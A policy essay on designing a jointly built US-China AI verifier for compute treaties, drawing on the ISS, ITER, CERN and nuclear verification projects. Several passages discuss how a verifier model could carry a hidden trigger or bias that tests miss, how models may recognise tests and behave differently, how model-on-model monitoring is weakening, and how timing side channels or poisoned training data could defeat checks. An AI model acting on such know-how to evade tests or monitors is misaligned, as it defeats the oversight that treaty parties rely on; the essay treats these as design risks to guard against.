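On 29 July 2021, the Russian laboratory module Nauka fired its thrusters without a command, a few hours after docking with the International Space Station. The station turned about one and a half times before controllers steadied it with other Russian engines. NASA could tell something was wrong without access to Nauka's software. Sharing only the interface works on the station because a dangerous fault in a closed module usually shows up outside it, as motion, heat, a loss of pressure or a change in voltage.

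A biased verifier would keep producing plausible reports. If it ignored one country's hidden training runs, its reports would look the same as if that country had complied.

Members could stage a breach and check whether the verifier detected it. This would expose a verifier that missed every country's cheating, but not one that was biased towards one country. Only that country could stage a breach in its own data centres, and it would have no reason to expose a bias that helped it.

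### What a member loses by leaving

A government that leaves ITER keeps its licences for the project's inventions but cannot take the reactor, whereas a government that left a joint AI verifier project could take a complete copy of the software. It could then study that copy for ways to deceive the verifier, so the remaining members would have to assume that it knew every weakness and replace the version in use.

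A departing state could keep a copy of the verifier, but without the rival's logs, the copy could check only that state's own compliance, which it already knows about. Both states would lose their view of each other's computing. A shared loss of this kind seems to have made governments hesitate in 2022, but this one is less frightening than a falling space station, and a state that planned to cheat would welcome the end of inspections at home. The ease of copying software therefore weakens, but does not remove, members' incentive to stay in a joint institution.

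A more awkward difference is what members learn from the work. ITER's members duplicated each other's work on parts because each wanted the experience. Bucknall and colleagues warn that joint AI safety research could improve a rival's capabilities, including harmful ones. They contrast this with the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Those devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about the weapons. Explaining a model that reads thousands of encrypted logs and detects a disguised training run would be riskier, because the skills needed to build it have many other uses.

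### Decades against months

ITER's members signed their agreement in 2006 and expect to fuse deuterium in 2035. They can plan over 29 years because the way hot gas behaves in a magnetic field won't change in that time. An AI verifier would have to work against people trying to deceive it, whose tools would keep improving.

If the verifier's developers release a new model every six months and both sides need three months to inspect it, the model in use would always be between three and nine months old. Faster inspection would find fewer problems, and keeping the same model for several years would give a side that wanted to cheat time to learn how it behaves.

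The treaty's limits would also go out of date. Another of Harack and colleagues' deliberately pessimistic premises is that better algorithms may quickly increase what a developer can achieve with the same computing power. If the computing needed for a given capability halved every year, a training run of 10²⁶ operations three years from now would match one of 8 × 10²⁶ today. To hold capabilities at the same level, the members would have to cut the limit to an eighth. If that required unanimity, as changing ITER's total budget does, one state with a promising model could block it.

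The verifier's buildings, seals, logging devices and rules for using signing keys could change much more slowly than the model, and might last for years. ITER and the ISS are better precedents for these parts than for the model.

### A device that both sides must trust

The inspected state, or host, must know that the verifier will not reveal its secrets, and the inspecting state must know that the verifier's reports are accurate. Nuclear experts call the first check certification and the second authentication. The two conflict in practice. Inspectors would like to take the device away after use and dismantle it, but by then it may hold the host's secrets. The host would like to keep the device in a locked room, but that would also let the host tamper with it.

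The big science facilities never had to solve this problem, but three nuclear projects tried to. Those projects are closer precedents for the device itself, though none involved an AI system.

### The 1988 nuclear explosions

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they did not ratify the treaty for 16 years, largely because they disagreed about how to check it. Seismometers in other countries could measure the shaking, but analysts had to know the rock at the test site to convert that measurement into an explosive yield. Making an explosion ten times larger raises its seismic magnitude by only about three quarters of a unit, and geology made Soviet tests near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, register about a third of a unit higher than equally large tests in Nevada. An analyst who ignored this difference would mistake a 100-kiloton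 Soviet test for one of more than 250 kilotons. In the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations, but many seismologists thought the evidence did not support the charge.

American and Soviet weapons scientists met in Geneva in 1987 to help the diplomats. They agreed to set off one explosion in each country, with both sides measuring the yield on site, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The Nevada test took place on 17 August 1988. According to a government statement from that day, published by the Reagan Library (1988), the Soviet test was planned for September.

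The American method, CORRTEX, used a cable in a separate hole about 15 metres from the bomb. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, explained that the shock wave crushed and short-circuited the cable, and that the speed at which this happened gave the yield. This worked because, in the same rock, an explosion eight times as powerful sends its shock wave twice as far in twice the time. Photographs in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *JVE at Nevada Test Site* show the US Air Force securing 130,000 pounds (59 tonnes) of the bulky equipment for the flight to the Soviet Union.

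Each team could trust its readings because it had brought its own instruments. The hosts could tolerate a foreign cable near their bomb because it recorded little except the shock wave. The protocol the two governments later negotiated further protected hosts by letting them block electrical signals that might reveal the bomb's design, and examine one of two identical sets of equipment while the visitors used the other. The treaty entered into force in 1990.

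Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought that meeting American physicists had mattered more than the measuring procedures. He may have been right about later cooperation, but the diplomats also needed a method that both sides had seen work. That method worked only for explosions whose time and place the host had announced, because the measuring cable had to be buried beside the test site beforehand. A verifier that measured declared training runs would likewise not help find an undeclared data centre.

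### The Trilateral Initiative

A cable could measure an explosion without revealing much about the bomb, but no comparable method existed for a warhead in storage. In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, began designing a way to check plutonium from dismantled weapons. Shea, who headed the IAEA office responsible for the work, recounted it in *The Trilateral Initiative*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars nuclear powers from helping other states acquire nuclear weapons, so IAEA inspectors could not see measurements that revealed a design. The experts looked for an instrument that could measure a warhead part without restrictions and without picking up anything secret, but found none.

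They settled on an information barrier, which is sealed equipment that takes the sensitive measurements, compares them with agreed public thresholds and shows only whether the object has passed. The experts chose three tests. The container had to hold plutonium, the plutonium had to contain at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, as in Russian and American weapons, and its mass had to exceed an agreed minimum. If a container held 3 kilograms and the minimum was 2, the inspectors would learn that it had passed but not that it held 3.

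Shea's group assumed that diverting about 1 per cent of the stock could matter strategically. In a store of 1,000 containers, that is ten. Inspectors would have to measure about 260 randomly chosen containers to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of ten substitutes.

A Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov built a prototype with American support and demonstrated it in 2009, seven years after the initiative ended. The prototype was never used under any agreement.

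The experts never fully solved the problem of authentication. The IAEA could build the equipment and let the states examine it, but that might take 18 months. The experts preferred to have the states build several copies and let the IAEA take one away to examine and seal the rest. Suppose a state rigged three of ten copies, and inspectors picked one at random to use and two more to dismantle. If dismantling always revealed tampering, the inspectors would find at least one rigged copy 53 per cent of the time. About 17.5 per cent of the time, they would use a rigged copy and find no tampering in the two they dismantled.

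The equipment could confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium but not that the plutonium had come from a warhead. The three parties also had not agreed what to do if a container failed the check, which could mean cheating, a broken detector or a clerical mistake.

In 2002 the working group nevertheless reported that it had found "no technical problem" that would prevent inspections. Politics was the larger obstacle. The United States wanted to submit whole plutonium cores, while Russia wanted to melt its cores into two-kilogram balls first. A separate agreement on disposing of plutonium had also diverted attention from the project. Then new presidents took office in both countries, and their administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea put it in a later conference abstract.

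### Britain and Norway

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which has renounced them, began a similar project in 2007. British scientists had already measured several of their own warheads and concluded that an outsider might work out parts of the warheads' design from the raw readings.

British and Norwegian engineers designed an information barrier together and tried it in Norway in June 2009, during a rehearsal of how inspectors would monitor the dismantling of a bomb. Norway played the nuclear power and Britain sent the inspectors. Cobalt-60, a radioactive material common in industry, stood in for plutonium, so a mistake could not reveal real secrets. Britain hosted a second exercise in December 2010, on how to admit foreign inspectors to a sensitive site.

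Britain and Norway designed the device together, so both understood how it should work, but they still had no sure way to show that a finished device matched the design. They were also allies, so the exercises could test procedures but not how the two sides would behave if each expected the other to cheat.

| Project | Who built the equipment | What they tried it on | What they left unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
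| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Each side brought its own | One nuclear explosion in each country | How to find undeclared tests |
| Trilateral Initiative, 1996–2002 | A Russian laboratory with American support | Prototype demonstrated in 2009, never put to use | Authentication, the origin of the plutonium, and what to do after a failure |
| Britain and Norway, from 2007 | Engineers from both countries | A cobalt source in a mock dismantling | Whether the finished device matched the design |

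Work on such instruments continues, and *A retrospective paper looking back 25 years at the U.S.-RF-IAEA Trilateral Initiative* notes that the American government funds several programmes to prepare experts for future arms control. In all three projects, the designers made authentication easier by keeping the question the instrument had to answer simple. An engineer can specify exactly what a plutonium detector should do, then check for anything extra. A verifier that used an AI model to judge complicated evidence would lose much of that advantage.

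### What engineers can prove about ordinary code

Ordinary programs, rather than an AI model, could do most of a verifier's work, such as encrypting the logs, adding up computing time and releasing the answer. Engineers can test such a program on many inputs or formally verify it, which means proving mathematically that it meets a written specification for every input the proof covers.

Formal verification used to take experts years, so few projects could do it, but this is changing quickly. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported in October that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries and had found bugs that people had missed for years. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 entry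 points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They mainly rule out crashes and memory errors. A verifier would need proofs of other properties, such as that no secret can leave the enclosure.

Rivals would not have to trust the AI model that wrote a proof. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that a proof checker, a small program that has itself been verified, rejects any invalid proof. Chinese and American engineers could therefore check proofs from each other's models on their own computers. The two sides would still have to agree on the specification, and a clever omission from it could do as much damage as a backdoor in the code.

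A specification can easily overlook information leaked through the timing of answers. If the enclosure can release only one yes-or-no answer about each state every month, it reveals 12 bits a year about that state, far too little to carry a chip design or a model's weights. But if the software can choose the second within an hour at which it answers, the timing could carry almost 12 more bits every month. The specification would therefore have to fix the timing as well as the content. Engineers would also have to check the hardware for leaks through radio signals or power use, which a proof about software does not cover.

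These methods help the inspected state more than the inspecting one. If proven code controlled the only way out of the enclosure, even a malicious AI model inside could leak very little, but it could still give the wrong answer.

### What tests can miss in a trained model

Engineers cannot write an exact specification for recognising two halves of a disguised training run, or prove from a large model's weights how it will classify every log, so they must rely heavily on tests.

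Tests catch accidental errors reasonably well. If a model gets 10,000 random cases right, a statistician can be 95 per cent confident that it fails on no more than about three in 10,000 cases of the same kind. A deliberately hidden trigger is much harder to find. If the trigger were one particular string of eight bytes in a log, there would be about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possibilities. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than half a million years.

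Choosing copies at random for inspection, as the Trilateral experts proposed, would not help detect hidden behaviour in a model either. If a state rigs three detectors out of ten, inspectors might happen to open one of the three. But every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one has a hidden behaviour, they all do, and detection depends on whether inspectors can recognise it. Random selection would still be useful for the chips and logging devices.

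Models also now often suspect that they are being tested, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour afterwards. The nuclear experts had a milder version of this problem. They had to calibrate their equipment with unclassified samples that might be quite unlike real warhead parts, but a plutonium detector cannot recognise a test sample and change its behaviour in response. Since neither rival would hand over real logs, they would probably have to test a verifier on invented ones, which a capable model might recognise as fake.

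A second model could monitor the first. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) explained in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that developers now commonly have one model review another's actions and written reasoning. But the researchers found that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they expected. They also wrote that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended. If rivals used this method, each should build one of the two models, for the same reason as with duplicate logging devices.

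More adversarial testing would help. Amodo described a testbed run by the startup Lucid Computing, where an independent attack team controls the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. This is a better standard than letting developers choose their own tests, but even a skilled attack team cannot show that no trigger remains.

The safest use of a model would be to flag suspicious records, which people or proven code would then check, so that no accusation rested on the model's output alone. The model could still help a party cheat by failing to flag suspicious records, so inspectors would also need to check some records it had not flagged.

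### What big science still offers

The nuclear projects show more about how to build a trusted instrument, but they were weak institutions. The Trilateral Initiative had no laboratory or treaty of its own. It relied on continued support from two governments, and the IAEA increasingly had to keep the work going. ITER has lasted much longer, through changes of government in many of its members, because it has a site, a permanent staff and members obliged to fund it. A joint verifier would need all three, and the nuclear projects show little about how to provide them.

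Harack and colleagues give another reason to consider big science. They think agreements to pool resources for a common goal can already be verified, because international institutions usually give their members enough information to see that nobody is misusing the shared resources. They acknowledge that most earlier cases had low stakes, with the exception of the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and four other countries created in the early 1950s to govern industries that had supplied their armies. But those countries were becoming allies, whereas the United States and China would be building a verifier because they were still rivals.

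The large facilities are therefore most useful as models for building the verifier, including how members pay for it, how they recruit and protect its engineers, and what they should demand from a host state. They offer much less guidance on what happens once the verifier starts judging its members.

A permanent laboratory could also become a substitute for inspections. Shea considered reviving the Trilateral Initiative as a joint study and thought governments would more easily support this, but he warned that it could become "a perpetual experiment". He also suggested that Russia and the United States could negotiate agreements to submit some plutonium within months. In *Nuclear Disarmament*, Shea and Rockwood argued that the 2002 model agreement could still be the basis for real ones. An institution like ITER might have kept the engineers at work after the two governments lost interest,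 but it could not have made either government open a storage site to inspectors.

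## Which arrangements would suit joint development of a verifier

The United States and China resumed official talks on AI in 2026. Their presidents agreed in Beijing in May to open a dialogue, and officials held its first session in September during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At a summit in Washington that month, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs. None of these announcements mentions a jointly built verifier.

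Testing is the topic in the US-China talks that comes closest to joint development of a verifier. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He added that they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences. Nine days later, in Shenzhen, President Xi Jinping called for coordination against AI's security risks, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent then said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week,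 the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres.

Most specialists recommend starting small. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends a modest exchange of technical practices rather than an arms-control deal, with technical experts in the delegations. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) favours joint discussion of safety testing but identifies verification and a lack of trust as obstacles in arms control. A RAND paper, summarised in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), assumes that keeping the option of later engagement open serves American interests.

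Starting to build the verifier would take more than political approval. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that both governments need agencies that can evaluate models and set thresholds, and that without them the leaders' backing produces "a channel rather than a process".

### Proposals for joint AI institutions

The most ambitious plan is for a laboratory that the United States and China would run together. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the merged laboratory to keep it the best in the world. Its staff would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. The two countries would split the computing power for running the models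 roughly equally.

Goldstein and Salib reject disarmament as a model. They argue that a state that gives up missiles can spend the money on something else, but a state that gives up advanced AI also loses its medical and economic benefits. Copying an AI model costs almost nothing, so sharing would let both countries keep up. Their proposed laboratory resembles CERN in its pooled money and single staff, though they do not cite CERN. They leave open who would vote, where the laboratory would be and how a country could leave.

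They ask what would stop a country from building a better model in secret and sharing an inferior one, and they answer that the joint laboratory should be kept ahead of everyone else. But neither government could be sure the laboratory was ahead without some way to detect secret training runs, so a joint laboratory would itself need a verifier.

Plans for a "CERN for AI" come mostly from Europe. In 2025 the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, published a blueprint for a European laboratory for trustworthy AI that like-minded countries outside the EU could also join. In February of that year, the European Commission used the same phrase for a partnership with industry to build large AI computing centres. Both plans borrow CERN's practice of sharing equipment that few members could afford alone, but neither is designed for rivals. China might have no more reason to trust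 a verifier built by a group of like-minded countries than one built by the United States.

In 2025, Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a British research group, proposed a different model, Intelsat, which the United States and a group of mostly Western countries founded in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. Members' votes matched their ownership shares, and Comsat, the American company in the venture, began with 61 per cent. On important questions, Comsat also needed the support of partners with at least 12.5 per cent. MacAskill and Hadshar think an international project to build artificial general intelligence, AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do, could take a similar form and benefit both the United States and its allies.

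Intelsat's voting rules would not suit rivals. The Soviet Union stayed out and helped to found a competing system, Intersputnik, in 1971. The order in which Intelsat's founders negotiated is a more useful model. They signed interim terms, launched their first satellite in 1965 and negotiated permanent terms only after the system was working. The permanent terms took effect in 1973 and capped any member's share of the board's votes at 40 per cent. Rivals could first sign an agreement that covered only the design and testing of a verifier, then negotiate how to use it once they had a prototype. That would postpone the hardest questions, but it would also let either government pay for research indefinitely without accepting inspections.

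All three proposed institutions would make AI more capable, or at least more widely available, whereas the builders of a verifier would want to share as little capability as possible.

### Which parts rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues worry that joint safety research could lead to backdoors, improve a rival's AI, advance AI capabilities everywhere, or expose secrets about other technologies. They think rivals could work together more easily on shared protocols, such as standards for reporting AI incidents, than on evaluating models.

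Some parts of a verifier would also be easier to share than others. Sharing the logging devices would carry little risk of advancing AI, because a method for proving how much computing a training run used probably does not help anyone train a better model. Designing them together could still expose details of the chips they monitor, though Bucknall and colleagues note that some proposed devices would not depend on a particular chip's specifications.

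The tests would be riskier to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that a test of whether an AI system can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train it to do so. By the same reasoning, a collection of well-disguised training runs would help engineers test a verifier but would also teach a government how to deceive one. RAND adds that research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which would help Chinese developers who are short of advanced chips.

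Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, thinks the United States and China could cooperate on assessing AI systems because the work would be largely technical. But he points out that many dangerous uses of AI also have military or intelligence value, and that neither country is likely to give up its ability to use them. Tools for finding software flaws are an example, because both countries' intelligence services would want to keep their best ones secret.

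Judging from these objections, the sensible division is to share the specification, the logging devices and the sealed enclosure, while each side keeps its attack tools to itself and reports only the flaws it finds. Bucknall and colleagues cite a precedent in international cryptographic standards, where countries agree on a security framework but keep their own implementations. A government could hold back a flaw to exploit later. The main protection against that is the other side's separate search, which may find the flaw too.

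Researchers could begin writing the verifier's specification before their governments agreed to build anything. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay, describes a 2024 glossary from the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing that lists American and Chinese definitions of AI terms side by side. A verifier's specification would need one agreed definition of each term, such as what counts as a single training run, because the verifier's program could apply only one. The essay credits private funding in part for the survival of the dialogue behind the glossary, but some of the Chinese bodies involved in AI safety research have direct government ties. American officials would probably treat a specification that such bodies helped write as a draft.

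### Matching arrangements to needs

The choices in this table are inferences from how the older facilities worked. No government has tried them on an AI verifier.

| Need | Best precedent | Change it needs | Main argument against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision rule | The ISS design committee, whose two co-chairs must agree | Limit objections to written requirements and set deadlines | Either rival could still stop the project |
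| Contributions | ITER's parallel production of important parts | Both rivals build every critical device, and a common fund pays for shared software and tests | It could nearly double the hardware cost, and both versions may contain the same mistake |
| Staffing | ISS liaison officers and ITER's independent staff | Put engineers from both sides on every component | Experts are scarce, and governments can put pressure on them |
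| Site | SESAME in Jordan, with ITER's legal protections | Build and test in a neutral country, without secret records from either rival | Export controls would still apply to the engineers, and the host could be dishonest |
| Information sharing | CERN's open hardware designs | Publish designs before joint discussion, but withhold flaws until engineers repair them | Manufacturers will keep some chip designs secret, and cheats can study the rest |
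| Exit | ITER's charge on members that leave | Deposit all designs and test records with the neutral host as work proceeds | Nobody can take back what a departing state has learned |

Withdrawal would do less damage during development than after the verifier was in use, because no state would yet depend on its findings. The exit clause should therefore protect the work, so that if one state left halfway through, the other could continue from the deposited designs and the first could rejoin without starting again. A state that left should still pay its share of any component already under construction, as at ITER.

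An exit clause cannot recover knowledge that has already been shared. Harack and colleagues similarly expect the risk of later misuse to limit agreements to share AI knowledge, even after several years of work on verification. Before sharing a technique, each government would have to decide whether it could tolerate the other side keeping it if the arrangement ended.

### Building everything twice

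For ordinary software, duplicate construction can take little effort. Each side separately builds the program from the same published code, using the same compiler (the tool that turns readable code into instructions for a chip). They then compare the two files byte for byte. If they have set up the process correctly, any difference suggests that one of their computers has changed the program.

Matching builds would not prove the compiler is safe, because it could insert the same backdoor on both sides. In 2005 David Wheeler, an American computer scientist, described a way to check a compiler for this. Engineers compile the suspect compiler's published source code with an unrelated compiler, use the resulting compiler to compile the same code again, and compare the output with the original suspect compiler. They could use an American and a Chinese compiler to check each other this way.

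Two teams could also write different programs from the same specification. This protects against a dishonest programmer, but less well against honest mistakes, because programmers tend to get the same difficult cases wrong. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a missile-defence program. At least two versions failed together on 1,255 of a million test cases, far more than would be expected if their errors were independent.

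Duplicating a trained model is harder still. The two sides could train it separately from the same data and code, on the same type of chip, and with enough care might get identical weights. Matching weights would show that neither side had secretly altered the training. But if someone planted misleading examples in the shared data, both copies would have the same hidden behaviour. Training two models on separately collected data would avoid this, though the models would disagree on some cases where nobody was cheating, and the engineers might be unable to tell which model was wrong.

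### Paired engineers and a neutral laboratory

Paired staff would help most where duplication is too expensive. Suppose a reviewer has a 90 per cent chance of noticing a particular flaw. If one American and one Chinese engineer review a component independently, both will miss an honest mistake one time in 100. A flaw that the Chinese side planted is more likely to survive, because the Chinese reviewer may have orders to ignore it. If so, only the American's review counts, and the flaw escapes one time in ten.

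Two reviewers from each side would bring the chance of a miss back to one in 100, if they worked independently. A verifier with 12 components would then need 48 reviewers, unless some covered several components. Knight and Leveson's result suggests that reviewers would tend to overlook the same things, so the true chance of a miss would be higher. It would help if one reviewer on each side read the code while the other attacked the finished device.

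Both sides would need somewhere to do this work. The China Focus essay suggests that Singapore is acceptable to both. Singapore hosted a conference in April 2025 that led to a statement on research priorities with 88 signatories from 11 countries. Protecting a laboratory from two powerful intelligence services would be far harder than hosting a conference. Still, the neutral state would mainly have to control the building, keep the records and carry out tests that both sides had specified, so it would not need to be as good at AI as its guests.

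### An acceptance test under three sets of rules

Suppose the United States, China and Singapore are building a verifier. A Chinese factory has delivered the first logging devices, which have passed every agreed performance test. American inspectors open several and find a small circuit whose purpose the drawings do not explain. The manufacturer says it is a factory test circuit, which many chips have. China and Singapore want to accept the devices, but the United States objects.

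None of the three older organisations has had to accept such a device, so the outcomes below are inferences from their rules. The judgements about trust are also inferences.

Under the ISS rules for design questions, an American chair would reject the devices. China could appeal, but the two co-chairs, one from each rival, would probably disagree. In the meantime, China could install the devices in its own data centres while the United States kept them out of American ones. The result would be the same with a Chinese chair, and Singapore's opinion would not change it. The United States would be left with suspect devices in the Chinese data centres it wanted to monitor.

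ITER's central staff check whether a part meets its specification. If they accepted the devices, the United States would have to ask the council to reverse the decision. Suppose that China and the United States each pay four ninths of the cost and Singapore pays one ninth, with votes to match, and that a proposal needs six of the nine votes, as in ITER's draft rules for construction. The United States would have only four votes, too few to reverse the decision. But if the council had to approve every critical component before use, China and Singapore would need six votes to approve the devices. They would have only five, so the United States could block the devices.

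With one vote for each state, as at CERN, China and Singapore would win by two to one, under either a simple majority or a two-thirds rule. If Singapore abstained, the vote would be tied and the devices would be rejected. Both rivals would know this in advance and would put heavy pressure on Singapore's government over a circuit that few of its ministers could understand. CERN's engineers normally accept parts themselves, so a council vote on a part would be unusual.

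| Rules | Result | Who prevails | Would the loser trust the verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS | Each rival follows its own view in its own data centres | China, in the data centres that concern the United States | No |
| ITER, if the staff accept parts | The devices stay, because the United States has four of the six votes it needs | China | Probably not |
| ITER, if the council must approve parts | The devices fail, because China and Singapore have five of the six votes they need | United States | Probably, since China could replace the devices |
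| CERN | The devices pass by two votes to one | China, with Singapore's help | Probably not |

The United States might be wrong about the circuit, or might be using it as an excuse for delay. If the members reject a sound device, China loses time and money building another. But if they accept a device that the United States believes is rigged, the United States will discount every reassuring report it produces, even if the device is sound. The second outcome is worse, which favours giving each rival a veto over components, although a veto would be a poor way to decide later whether a state had cheated.

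### Limits on the veto

An unlimited veto would let a government that had lost interest in the agreement object to one component after another. The members could reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on the valid reasons for rejection. In the example, the specification should require the drawings to explain every circuit. The United States would then have to cite that requirement rather than simply say that it distrusted the factory.

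The tests need some secrecy, because a builder who knew them could prepare a device to pass them. Harack and colleagues list "transparent infrastructure; secret test content" as a best practice for verification. Both sides would know how the device and the test equipment worked, but each would keep its own test cases hidden until the device arrived.

If the tests are secret, a government acting in bad faith could inspect the device first and then invent a test that the device was bound to fail. To prevent this, each side could give Singapore a digital fingerprint of its tests, a short number calculated from the test files, before inspecting the device. The fingerprint would not reveal the contents of well-protected files, but it would no longer match if anyone altered them. The rivals would also have to agree on what kinds of test were fair, or one of them could include an impossible test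 from the start.

After the American objection, Singapore's laboratory might have 60 days to open more devices and trace the circuit, with engineers from both rivals present. If the circuit did only what the manufacturer said, China could correct the drawings or permanently disable the circuit. If the United States still rejected the device, an American factory could supply its own version, and each data centre would hold both. China would have the same right to examine and reject the American device.

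Deadlines would limit the delay. If each rival objected once to each of 12 components, and each objection took 60 days to settle, the laboratory would need almost four years to settle all 24 one after another. If it could work on all the components at once, taking the two objections to each in turn, it would need about four months. The laboratory's capacity would therefore strongly affect how much delay the veto could cause, and the common fund should pay for that capacity before the first component arrives.

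The procedure cannot force the two governments to agree. If each rejects the other's devices even after the neutral laboratory has found nothing wrong with them, they will have no verifier. Outvoting one government would produce a finished verifier, but that government would not trust its findings.
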